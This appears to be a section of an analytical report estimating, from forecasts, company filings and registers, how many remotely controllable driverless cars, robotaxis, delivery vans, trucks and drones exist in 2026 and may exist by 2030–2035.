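Forecasters use the car industry's scale of automation, which is numbered differently from the control levels. Supervised driving is Level 2. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away in certain situations but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

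In an earlier forecast, Goldman Sachs expected Level 3 cars to make up as much as 10% of world car sales in 2030 and Level 4 cars about 2.5%, down from its previous estimates of 12% and 3.5%. In a market of 87 million cars a year, the lower shares come to about 8.7 million and 2.2 million cars. The same forecast put Level 3 at 1–2% of sales in 2026. If the two levels' combined share rises steadily from 1.5% in 2026 to 12.5% in 2030, buyers will have bought about 30 million such cars by the end of that year. This total is close to an upper limit because the 10% was a maximum.

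Goldman Sachs expected 40–60% of new cars in 2040 to have Level 3 automation or higher. A straight line between the two dates gives 26–36% in 2035, or 23 to 32 million cars that year. Roughly 120 to 150 million would have been sold since 2026, without subtracting those scrapped. Most would still need a driver at times.

The bank's 2026 forecast of 3 million autonomous vehicles on American roads in 2035, about 1% of the total, seems to contradict this. Americans buy around 16 million vehicles a year, so even a 26% share would be over 4 million cars with conditional or full automation in 2035 alone. The 3 million probably excludes conditional automation, because the same forecast puts drivers' worldwide spending on software for Levels 3 to 5 at over $50 billion by 2035. If all of that came from subscriptions at $299 a month, Tesla's price for the software in its new two-seater, it would take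 14 million subscribed cars, or 42 million at a third of the price. If the 3 million does include conditional automation, Goldman Sachs has become much more cautious.

Tesla's fleet is easier to project. Tesla's *Q4 2025 Delivery Consensus* combines the forecasts of about twenty analysts, who expected deliveries to rise from 1.75 million in 2026 to 3.02 million in 2029. Tesla delivered 1.32 million cars in the first nine months of 2026, which is in line with that forecast. Under this forecast, Tesla would have delivered 11 to 13.5 million cars with AI4 or newer hardware by the end of 2029, and 14 to 16.5 million by the end of 2030 if sales stayed at their 2029 level. Meeting Musk's target of 5 million cars a year in 2030 would add another 2 million to the 2030 total.

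If subscriptions kept doubling every 16 months, they would reach about 15 million at the end of 2030. That would require nearly every suitable Tesla to have one, which is hard to believe because so many are in countries that have not approved the software. Between 5 and 10 million seems more likely.

### Whether to count them as driverless

There is a reasonable case for already counting supervised cars with driverless machines. Their software can command every movement the car makes, and much the same car can run without a driver, as the Model Y robotaxi does. The person at the wheel may also be a weak safeguard. Inattentive drivers were the reason for Tesla's 2023 recall. Drivers can also intervene only when they are in the car, and most private cars are parked and empty for most of the day.

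One argument against is that the same driver can usually brake or take the wheel if the car does something strange. Many drivers would react slowly, but a car that suddenly behaved dangerously would get their attention faster than one that drifted gently out of its lane. Tesla states that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Nobody has shown that the software can drive millions of customers' cars unaided on every kind of road, and an unsupervised car might stop at the first junction it couldn't handle.

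That last point matters less for deliberate harm than for a taxi service, because only the taxi service needs software that almost never crashes the car. But the software would still need some competence to keep many cars moving long enough to hurt many people, and it is unclear how well the present software drives without supervision. The most defensible treatment is to keep the cars at the third control level today and count the 3 to 5.7 million newer Teslas separately, as cars that might reach the fourth level through a software release.

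Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, doesn't fit this compromise. Tesla began inviting private buyers in November 2026, at $29,990. Musk said the company would sell "a few" in December, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He added that Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do so isn't finished. Privately owned Cybercabs will be at the fourth control level from the day of delivery.

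## Robotaxis, driverless trucks and delivery vans

Robotaxis, driverless trucks and delivery vans already travel with nobody aboard, so placing them at the fourth control level requires no assumptions about future software. Few exist so far. Operators had about 14,000 robotaxis worldwide in late 2026. Chinese firms probably had more driverless delivery vans than that, and driverless trucks on public roads probably numbered in the hundreds. But the robotaxi fleet has roughly doubled in a year, and forecasts for 2035 range from 700,000 to 6 million robotaxis.

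### Robotaxi fleets by operator

The Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide report their fleet sizes in stock-exchange filings. The other figures come from press reports, a Texas register and estimates based on mileage, and the figure for smaller operators is little more than a guess.

| Operator | Robotaxis | Date in 2026 | Safety driver aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000–4,600 | October–November | not in its passenger service |
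| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September | probably in some newer cities |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October | in some places |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | 1,500–2,500, estimated | third quarter | in some places |
| Tesla | 560–1,840 | October–November | in some places |
| Zoox | 50–300, estimated | late 2026 | no, the car has no steering wheel |
| Others | 300–1,500, estimated | late 2026 | often |
| World | 11,000–16,000 | late 2026 | |

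Fleet totals usually include cars with a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car ready to take over, although these cars belong at the third control level. The number of robotaxis operating without a safety driver is therefore somewhat below 14,000.

Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) shows that its fleet is at different stages of deployment in different cities. In Guangzhou, the company runs a driverless service over more than 1,000 square kilometres. It has only begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou and Chongqing. In Zagreb, its first rides without staff, in September, were open only to invited passengers.

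WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports about 4,100 driverless vehicles, just over half of them robotaxis. The rest include buses and street sweepers. About 600 of the robotaxis are in the Middle East, up from 400 three months earlier. Abroad, local partners pay for the cars and run most of the service, while WeRide supplies the driving software and remote support. A count by owner would therefore split the fleet among several firms, although all of it runs on WeRide's software.

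Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest robotaxi fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 cars on 19 October. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduced a breakdown by city that Bloomberg had published in September.

| Metropolitan region | Waymo robotaxis | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
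| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50–60 each |

The rows add up to between 3,700 and 4,000, depending on how many cars "dozens" means, which fits DiMauro's total well. At least two-thirds of the cars are in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

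### Registered cars and working cars

Texas has required companies that test or run automated vehicles to report their fleets to the state since 28 May 2026. On that date Waymo had 577 vehicles there and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By 17 November Waymo had 1,321 and Tesla had 1,507, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

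Waymo's 1,321 registered cars in Texas are far more than the roughly 500 that the city breakdown shows there eleven weeks earlier. Waymo may have expanded very fast in the autumn, but more likely many of the cars were not yet in service, since a registered car doesn't necessarily carry passengers. Replacing the 500 with 1,321 raises Waymo's total to about 4,600, the upper figure in the table of operators.

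The gap is wider for Tesla. By 26 November the company had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, including 285 in a single day, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Adding the 734 Model Ys on the register nine days earlier gives about 1,840 Teslas.

Distance driven gives another estimate of how many cars are working. Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week without a safety driver in the second quarter, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). That is about 1,000 miles per car per week for a fleet of around 3,800. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor in their best week, in October, which would take about 560 cars averaging the same distance as Waymo's. The true number may be higher if Tesla's cars spend more time parked.

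Counts based on sightings can instead be far too low. In September Lambert reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (2026) that only eight Tesla robotaxis had been active in Austin over seven days. Less than four weeks later Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in the city in one week, which would require hundreds of cars. Either Tesla deployed them within a month, or the September count missed most of the fleet.

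Tesla's weekly figures are more informative about driverless cars than its total mileage. The company announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a safety monitor aboard.

The same conversion gives a rough fleet size for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That is 1.6 million miles a week, which 1,600 cars would cover at Waymo's weekly mileage per car. The fleet could be as large as 2,500, because city traffic in China may well be slower and some of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan were probably idle after an outage there in March. Some of the distance may have come from test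 cars with staff aboard.

Smaller operators add to the uncertainty. Quartz (2026) reported that the first Texas register listed 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Amazon's Zoox. The register covers testing as well as passenger service, so not all of those cars ran without staff. Several Chinese firms also have small fleets, but reliable totals are hard to find.

### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

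DiMauro reported that Waymo intends to use part of a $5 billion loan to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The numbers come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Waymo had not confirmed them when that report appeared.

A fivefold increase in a little over 14 months implies this doubling time:

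14.4 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 6.2 months

The schedule behind this average is very uneven. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 cars between 19 October and 31 December means doubling in ten weeks, or adding about 55 cars a day. Going from 8,000 to 20,000 during 2027 requires a slower pace, doubling about every nine months. Even in Texas, where Waymo's registrations grew quickly, the company added just 744 cars between late May and mid-November. The 2026 target therefore looks too ambitious unless Waymo has thousands of finished cars in storage. The 2027 target is more believable, though a year's delay would not be surprising.

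Waymo's recent growth on the road has also been slower than planned. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, nearly double the figure a year earlier. That suggests its mileage is doubling about once a year in its most developed market.

Pony.ai has a more modest target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Its fleet grew by 793 in the third quarter, from 1,975 to 2,768, and needs to grow by a similar number, 732, in the fourth. At the third-quarter growth rate, the fleet would double in about six months. WeRide's fleet grew by 26% in a quarter, a rate at which it would double in about nine months.

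Plans abroad are less firm. Pony.ai's filing says the company is still negotiating agreements for more than 4,000 robotaxis in foreign markets. 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, describes the same number as a commitment by Uber and other partners. The filing is the safer basis for a count, so forecasts should not treat any of these vehicles as ordered.

Zoox has permission to grow well beyond its present size. In July 2026 the American road-safety regulator allowed it to charge for rides in a limited number of cars without steering wheels. Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, gives the limit as 2,500 cars a year, whereas Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, gives it as 2,500 over two years. American law normally caps such exemptions by twelve-month period, so Popa is probably right. Amazon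 hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 Zoox cars a year at a plant near Silicon Valley.

Tesla has announced the largest factory plans. It intends to spend €3 billion on its site near Berlin, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year after production starts in 2029. At full capacity, one year's output would be about 70 times the size of today's global robotaxi fleet. There is no evidence yet that Tesla could find enough streets, permits and passengers to run that many as robotaxis, though private buyers will take some.

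### Six million robotaxis or fewer than one million

Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1 million robotaxis in 2030 and 6 million in 2035. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expects between 700,000 and 3 million in 2035 (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger et al., 2026, *Here at Last*).

| Forecast | Starting count | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, world | about 7,000 in 2025 | 1 million | 6 million |
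| Goldman Sachs, China | 14,000 in 2026 | 705,000 | 3.1 million |
| BCG, world | | | 0.7–3 million |
| BCG, base scenario for China | | | 850,000 |
| BCG, base scenario for the United States | | | 350,000 |
| BCG, base scenario for Europe | | | 120,000 |

Goldman Sachs's world forecast falls into a very fast phase and a slower one. The yearly growth factor is the fifth root of the total growth in each period:

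2025 to 2030: (1,000,000 / 7,000)^(1/5) = 2.7

2030 to 2035: (6,000,000 / 1,000,000)^(1/5) = 1.4

The fleet would double every eight months until 2030 and about every two years after that. Growth in 2026 has been slower than the eight-month doubling requires. A 2.7-fold increase from 7,000 would bring the fleet to about 19,000 robotaxis at the end of the year, compared with 14,000 in the latest counts. To reach a million by the end of 2030, the fleet would now have to almost triple every year.

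If the fleet instead doubled every year, as it has recently, there would be about 220,000 robotaxis at the end of 2030 and 7 million at the end of 2035. The 2030 figure is far below Goldman Sachs's forecast, but the 2035 figure is above it. Reaching BCG's lower limit would require growth of about 54% a year from now on, and reaching its upper limit about 82%. Forecasts for 2035 can differ almost ninefold even when the growth rates behind them are hard to tell apart in any single year.

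Goldman Sachs's forecast for China is more doubtful. The bank expected 14,000 robotaxis there in 2026, which is roughly the number in the whole world. Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go probably have about 6,000 in China between them, and smaller firms might bring the total to 7,000 or 8,000. The fleet would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to get from 14,000 to the 705,000 the bank forecast for 2030, and would have to more than triple each year if it started from half as many.

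The two firms disagree even more about countries outside China. Subtracting China from Goldman Sachs's world total leaves 2.9 million robotaxis in 2035. BCG's base scenario has 470,000 in the United States and Europe combined, and BCG expects poorer countries, where drivers cost less, to follow much later, perhaps only after 2040.

WeRide's robotaxis in China average 21 trips a day each. At that rate, 6 million cars would provide about 46 billion trips a year, around four times as many as Uber handled in 2024, including food deliveries. Goldman Sachs expects $415 billion of robotaxi revenue in 2035, or about $9 a trip. That price is not unreasonable, but the forecast seems to depend on robotaxis taking over much of the world's taxi business and attracting many people who now drive themselves, walk or use buses.

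Goldman Sachs counts only commercial fleets, so its forecast leaves out any private Teslas that a software release might make driverless.

### How BCG's model limits growth

BCG builds its forecast city by city. It estimates that an operator needs up to two years and $15–30 million to start a commercial service in a new American city. Regulatory approval can take about two years, and so can arranging charging stations, parking and staff. Mapping, testing and the launch take another 6 to 18 months, though some of this work can run in parallel.

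After the launch, the operator adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that it needs at least three years to cover a third of its target area and six to ten years to cover 80%. Their summary gives a shorter estimate of four to six years for an entire service area. The target area is only about a fifth of a typical sprawling American urban area.

Demand limits how large robotaxi fleets can grow. BCG expects robotaxis in wealthy cities to eventually replace 55–85% of taxi and ride-hailing trips, but only a minority of private car trips. In its survey, only 30–35% of Americans and Europeans were willing to use a robotaxi, compared with about 60% of Chinese respondents.

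An operator has to reach 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities, or 1,000 to 2,000 per city, before its fares cover its operating costs. If it adds 300 cars a year in each city, this would take between three and seven years, and the operator would depend on investors until then.

Under these assumptions, an operator that chose a new city today would open there at the end of 2028 and have about 2,100 cars in place by the end of 2035, adding 300 a year. BCG's base scenario of 1.3 million cars would take more than 600 such launches, counting each operator in each city separately. By comparison, Apollo Go is present in 30 cities and Waymo in 15. BCG's forecast is therefore out of reach at the pace it describes. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect better technology to shorten the process, so much of BCG's total depends on an improvement that has not happened yet. Goldman Sachs's forecast of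 6 million would need either nearly 2,900 launches at the same pace or a far larger improvement.

BCG's range is slightly low for San Francisco, Waymo's largest market. Waymo already had a couple of hundred cars in the city when California allowed it to charge for driverless rides there in August 2023. Three years later it had more than 1,200 in the region, so it had added a little over 300 a year. It has grown much more slowly in Phoenix, where it has just over 500 cars after about six years of public driverless service.

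The rate may already be rising. Between May and November, Waymo added cars in four Texas cities at a rate of about 390 per city per year, though some of those cars were probably not in use. Its plan for 2027 would raise the rate to roughly 700 per city per year, by adding 16,000 cars in 14 months across its 15 American cities, London, Tokyo, Singapore and one city in Canada. If Waymo achieves this, BCG's model will need to be replaced.

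BCG's statement that robotaxis make up less than 1% of taxi and ride-hailing fleets, even in San Francisco and Beijing, deserves caution. The San Francisco region has 1,200 Waymos, so it would need more than 120,000 taxis and ride-hailing cars in total. The statement might be true if the count includes everyone who ever drives for Uber or Lyft, but such a count understates the importance of robotaxis, because a Waymo works most of the day while many human drivers work a few hours a week.

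Money seems a weaker limit for Waymo than for its rivals. Entering another 15 cities at BCG's prices would cost $225–450 million, less than a tenth of its new loan. Chinese operators have cheaper cars. Baidu's sixth-generation model costs 204,600 yuan, or about $30,000, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). Baidu said in 2025 that each of its cars in Wuhan earned enough to cover the direct cost of running it, which is an easier standard to meet than making the whole company profitable.

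Demand may become the tighter limit. In California, Waymo's mileage rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its rides fell by 3%. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41% to almost 48%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but he also mentions cars driving around future service areas and the gradual return to motorways after a pause. September was a record month, with 1.53 million rides, 50% more than a year earlier, but each extra car seems to be bringing in fewer rides than before.

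Driverless cars also need remote staff. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles. At that rate, a car that drives 1,000 miles a week gets help about five times. Goldman Sachs estimates that the industry currently has six vehicles per human supervisor and expects 26 in 2035. A million cars would need about 167,000 supervisors at the current ratio, and six million would need about 230,000 at the 2035 ratio.

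A single failure can also stop growth elsewhere. In late March 2026 many Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped abnormally, and commercial service was suspended across the city. In November Apollo Go was still testing there to restore service in stages. 虎嗅网 cites a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that regulators ordered the whole industry to carry out self-inspections and that several companies slowed their expansion. BCG had warned in January that one major incident could delay expansion for years, but the Wuhan stoppage seems to have delayed the industry by only months, and Pony.ai and WeRide grew quickly afterwards.

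On this evidence, a fleet of 100,000 to 500,000 robotaxis in 2030 is more likely than a million. BCG's range for 2035 looks reasonable, but its upper half looks more likely than its lower half. Operators have doubled their fleets in the year since BCG warned of slow growth, and they need less than one doubling a year to reach 3 million by 2035.

### China's driverless delivery vans

Driverless delivery vans probably outnumber robotaxis. The Chinese makers Neolix and Zelos had each put more than 10,000 on the road by around the end of 2025. Most are low, box-shaped vehicles with no cab that carry parcels from courier depots to neighbourhood collection points. Together, the two fleets would have at least 20,000 vans in late 2026 if they had stopped growing, and more than 40,000 if they had doubled during the year. A range of 20,000 to 50,000 for late 2026 is reasonable, though far less certain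 than the figure for robotaxis.

Vans are easier to deploy, partly because they carry no passengers, so a van that gets stuck delays a parcel but strands nobody. They travel slowly and can repeat the same few routes every day, so the maker doesn't have to prepare its software for a whole city at once. They are also cheap enough for a courier company to buy in bulk. They still need each city's permission to use its roads, so BCG's argument about city-by-city growth applies to them too, though less strongly.

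The vans change the answer to the question of who controls the largest driverless fleet. Waymo has a little over 4,000 cars, whereas Neolix and Zelos each have more than twice as many vehicles running on their software. But a delivery van is lighter and slower than a car, so a fleet of 10,000 vans could do much less damage than 10,000 robotaxis. (Pavement delivery robots are smaller still.)

Forecasts for the vans are scarce and of doubtful quality. If a fleet of 30,000 vans doubled every year, it would reach 480,000 by the end of 2030, more than the likely number of robotaxis. But courier companies will need only a limited number of vans, and the firms that have already bought them probably have the most suitable routes.

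Other driverless vehicles add little to the total. WeRide's buses, street sweepers and similar machines number about 1,800.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks are the smallest of these fleets on public roads. The American company Aurora began regular driverless runs in Texas in 2025 with a handful of trucks and aimed for a couple of hundred by the end of 2026. Pony.ai has started mass production of its fourth-generation truck and is deploying it in Jiangmen and at Mawan port in Shenzhen. It has also begun building a driverless light truck, between a van and a heavy truck in size, for city deliveries.

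Mines have used driverless trucks for much longer and probably have a few thousand worldwide. Some are enormous, but they work on closed sites far from most people, so they add little to the risk of population-scale harm.

Cost explains why there are so few driverless trucks on the roads. Goldman Sachs estimates that a driverless truck in the United States cost $8.56 a mile to run in 2025, more than three times the $2.55 for a truck with a driver. It expects the two costs to be equal in 2028, and by 2035 it expects the driverless cost to fall to $2.03 and the cost with a driver to rise to $2.84. The equipment that makes a truck driverless now adds $125,000–150,000 to its price and should add $35,000–40,000 in 2035. A driverless truck can also keep going after 11 hours of driving, when American rules require a human driver to rest.

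The bank gives its American truck forecast in dollars, $16 billion in 2030 and $105 billion in 2035. A rough fleet size follows if customers pay about as much per mile as a truck with a driver costs, in which case $105 billion buys 37 billion miles. If each truck drives 150,000 to 250,000 miles a year, well above what one human driver can manage, the fleet would be roughly 150,000 to 250,000 trucks in 2035 and, by the same method, 24,000 to 40,000 in 2030. Both fleets would be smaller if the forecast includes sales of the trucks themselves.

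A forecast of 760,000 driverless trucks in China by 2035 implies a fleet three to five times the size of the American one. That is about a quarter of the number of robotaxis Goldman Sachs expects in China (3.1 million), but a fully loaded heavy truck can weigh around 20 times as much as a car. Because the forecast starts from so few vehicles, it depends more on assumptions about future costs than on present growth. If driverless trucks don't become cheaper than human drivers around 2028, perhaps because Chinese drivers' wages are low, most of the 760,000 will arrive after 2035.

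## Delivery drones and other civilian drones

Most civilian drones have a pilot nearby with a radio controller, and nobody farther away can make them take off. Delivery drones are the main exception. A central system dispatches them, they fly far beyond their operators' sight, and they sit on a charger between orders. The United States had perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 delivery drones in late 2026, out of 2 to 3 million civilian drones.

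### Many deliveries, few aircraft counts

The largest operator is Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to rural hospitals in Rwanda. Its first million deliveries took 2,684 days and its second million took 699, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway*. It passed 2 million in January 2026 and had reached 2.5 million by July, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). That is about 2,800 deliveries a day worldwide over that period.

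The pace has risen since. By early November, Zipline had made more than a million deliveries in 2026 in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone, according to *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026). Its worldwide total had grown by only half a million by mid-July, so at most about half of the Dallas deliveries came before then, and the service there must have averaged at least 4,400 a day afterwards.

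None of these figures is a count of aircraft. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026), a running profile of the company, lists 30 questions the site sent Zipline in September. Zipline answered some, but not the one about how many aircraft it has in service in the United States. Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone company, answered none of the site's questions. The profile does report that four aircraft carry about 20 prescriptions a week for a hospital in Ohio.

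| Operator | What it usually publishes | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline | deliveries | 2.5 million since 2016, by July 2026 |
| Amazon Prime Air | sites and towns served | 11 American sites, August 2026 |
| Wing | stores served | more than 270 Walmart locations planned in 2027 |
| Meituan, China | deliveries and routes | over 600,000 deliveries by late 2025 |
| Manna, Ireland | deliveries | over 200,000 by late 2025 |

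The Meituan and Manna figures are approximate, and both companies have probably grown a good deal since.

Amazon measures its drone delivery service by the number of towns it reaches, which is a poor guide to fleet size. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's own site, announced that the service would reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times as many as in August. Each site covers about 175 square miles, which currently includes seven or eight towns. At that ratio Amazon would need about 66 sites, so it would have to open 55 more in a little over four months. It could manage with fewer sites around Chicago, where the suburbs are small and close together.

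Amazon reported thousands of drone deliveries a day in August and hundreds of thousands since January. Its internal target for the year was a million, according to *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026). In Britain, Amazon has one site, in Darlington, more than a decade after Jeff Bezos predicted drone delivery within about five years. The regulator limits the site to 100 deliveries a day, and its permission runs out on 31 December.

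Wing's filings come closest to giving an aircraft count. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a plan for up to 75 sites with up to 24 aircraft each, or up to 1,800 aircraft in one metropolitan area. If all 270 Walmart locations had 24 aircraft each, Wing would need about 6,500. Both totals assume maximums that Wing asked the FAA to assess and may never reach.

### Estimating a fleet from deliveries

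A delivery figure can be turned into a rough fleet size:

drones needed = deliveries per day / deliveries per drone per day

In August 2026 Uber and Zipline announced that they aim to make a million drone deliveries a day, a target Uber wants to reach by 2029 (Chen, 2026, *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*). If each drone makes 30 deliveries a day, they would need about 33,000 aircraft (1,000,000 / 30).

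Thirty deliveries per drone per day is a demanding assumption. About 95% of Zipline's flights take place between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., so a drone making 30 deliveries in that period has half an hour for each, including collecting the package, lowering it to the customer and recharging. Wing's Houston plan has 24 aircraft making 400 deliveries a day, or about 17 each. Zipline's Dallas approval allows 400 flights a day from a site with up to 20 docks, or 20 per dock.

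| Deliveries per drone per day | Basis | Drones for 1 million deliveries | With 20% spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Wing's Houston plan | 60,000 | 72,000 |
| 20 | Zipline's Dallas approval | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 30 | assumption | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| 50 | optimistic assumption | 20,000 | 24,000 |

Meal deliveries make the lower rates more likely, because people order meals at the same times of day. If a tenth of a day's orders came in the busiest hour and each drone could complete two in that hour, the companies would need 50,000 drones, many of which would be idle in the afternoon. A range of 40,000 to 70,000 drones, including spares, is more realistic than 33,000.

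Zipline could build that many. Dina puts the capacity of Zipline's factory near San Francisco at up to 20,000 aircraft a year, so three years at full output would supply 60,000. But a growing share of them would replace old drones. If a delivery drone lasts three years, a fleet of 50,000 loses nearly 17,000 a year.

The formula implies that today's fleet is small. Zipline's 4,400 deliveries a day in Dallas need 220 drones if each makes 20 deliveries a day, or 440 if each makes 10. Amazon and Wing probably have fleets of similar size, and all three companies must have spares, test aircraft and drones waiting for new sites to open, so a total of 1,000 to 5,000 is plausible. The formula can underestimate fleets whose drones fly less often. The hospital in Ohio has four drones that average less than one delivery a day each, but assuming 20 a day would give an estimate of only one drone.

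### The American civilian fleet

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the most detailed count of civilian drones in its *Compendium to FAA Aerospace Forecast 2026-2046*. Despite the title, the drone forecasts stop at 2030. They also exclude the effects of proposed rules.

| Group | End of 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, 250 g to 25 kg | 424,516 | 540,845 | 0.47–1.49 million |
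| Recreational, 250 g to 25 kg | 1.55 million | 1.62 million | 0.43–2.04 million |
| Under 250 g | 885,000 | 600,000 | |
| Over 25 kg | 8,637 | 55,509 | |
| Total | 2.87 million | 2.82 million | |

The FAA expects the total fleet to stay roughly flat until 2030. At the forecast rate, the commercial fleet would take about 14 years to double. Older FAA figures are much higher, such as the 842,000 commercial drones at the end of 2023 reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Contrasting fortunes for drone and AAM sectors in new FAA traffic forecast*. Most of the difference arises because the agency no longer counts aircraft whose registration has lapsed.

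Commercial owners have to register every aircraft, so that row is the most reliable, although about a quarter of them told the FAA's 2025 survey that they flew only for fun. Recreational owners can cover several aircraft with one registration. The FAA therefore multiplies the number of owners by the average number of drones they report flying: 2.8 for most owners, and 5.0 for those with three or more on file. But these numbers don't produce the published result:

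296,277 × 2.8 + 26,802 × 5.0 = about 964,000

The FAA puts the recreational fleet at 1.59 million aircraft in its text and 1.55 million in its table. It may have used another average in the document, 4.9 aircraft per owner, which gives about 1.58 million. If the lower averages are right, the recreational fleet is closer to one million and the American total is closer to 2.3 million.

The forecast for the smallest drones is also hard to believe. The FAA assumes that a third of them wear out every year, so holding the fleet at 600,000 would take about 200,000 new ones each year. Almost all drones of this size are imported, and imports fell from 310,000 in 2024 to 9,500 in 2025. If imports stayed that low, the fleet would shrink to about 145,000 by 2030.

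The number of drones over 25 kg limits how large Zipline's and Amazon's fleets can be, because Zipline's newer model weighs 63 pounds (29 kg) with a full load and Amazon's weighs 78 pounds (35 kg) empty. At least 2,000 of the 8,637 aircraft in this group were probably crop sprayers registered in the previous two years, so Zipline and Amazon together are unlikely to have had more than about 6,600 of these drones at the end of 2025. Wing's drones are too light to be included in this group.

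The FAA expects the heavy group to double about every 22 months. Owners registered 4,161 heavy drones for uses other than spraying in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, and some were presumably delivery drones. But the agency treats imports as one of its better predictors of this group, and the import data contain obvious errors. More than half of the "large" drones imported in 2025 came from Thailand and Croatia, at average prices of $64 and $36. Those prices are far too low for 25 kg aircraft, so importers must have entered toys or parts under the wrong code.

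### China, farm drones and DJI

China's aviation regulator had about 2.2 million drones registered at the end of 2024, up from about 1.3 million a year earlier. Part of that rise probably came from rules that took effect in January 2024 and require owners to register. The Chinese total is probably between 3 and 4 million now, which would put it ahead of the United States. The worldwide civilian stock may be between 5 and 10 million. These counts exclude the millions of small drones that armies now buy each year.

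Farm drones are the largest working fleet. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, reported that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Adding other makers' drones and two years of growth suggests a total of 500,000 to 800,000 in late 2026, most of them in China. They spray crops and spread seed or fertiliser, and the bigger models, when full, weigh more than a delivery drone.

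Estimates usually put DJI's share of the world market at 70% or more. The FAA estimates China's share of the commercial market at roughly 90%, which is consistent, since DJI has Chinese competitors. Both are shares of sales, and DJI's share of drones in use could differ. If it is also about 70%, DJI made 3.5 to 7 million of the world's civilian drones.

American policy is reducing that share. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made models, with some exceptions, though owners may keep flying the drones they have. Imports had already fallen sharply. China and Hong Kong supplied only 38% of small drones imported in 2025, according to customs figures, but the country listed on a customs form doesn't identify the maker. The FAA also warns that most American manufacturers still depend on Chinese batteries, motors and flight controllers.

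### Why a registered drone is rarely a remotely controllable one

A typical hobby drone is in storage almost all the time, with its battery removed or run down. To fly it, the owner charges the battery, carries the drone outside and steers with a handheld radio controller, often using a phone as the screen. The maker can offer software updates through the phone, but the drone can't receive them while it is off. A remote server also can't make the drone take off.

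These drones spend little time in the air, according to the FAA's survey. Most recreational owners belong to a group that averaged 45 flights a year of 17 minutes each, or about 13 hours. Commercial operators averaged between 13 and 25 hours per aircraft. If these averages hold for the whole fleet, about 500 recreational and 600 to 1,200 commercial drones are in the air over the United States at an average moment. Even if ten times as many flew on a sunny Saturday, they would be about 1% of the roughly 1.4 to 2 million drones in the two groups. The true figures may be lower, because keen pilots are more likely to answer a survey about drones.

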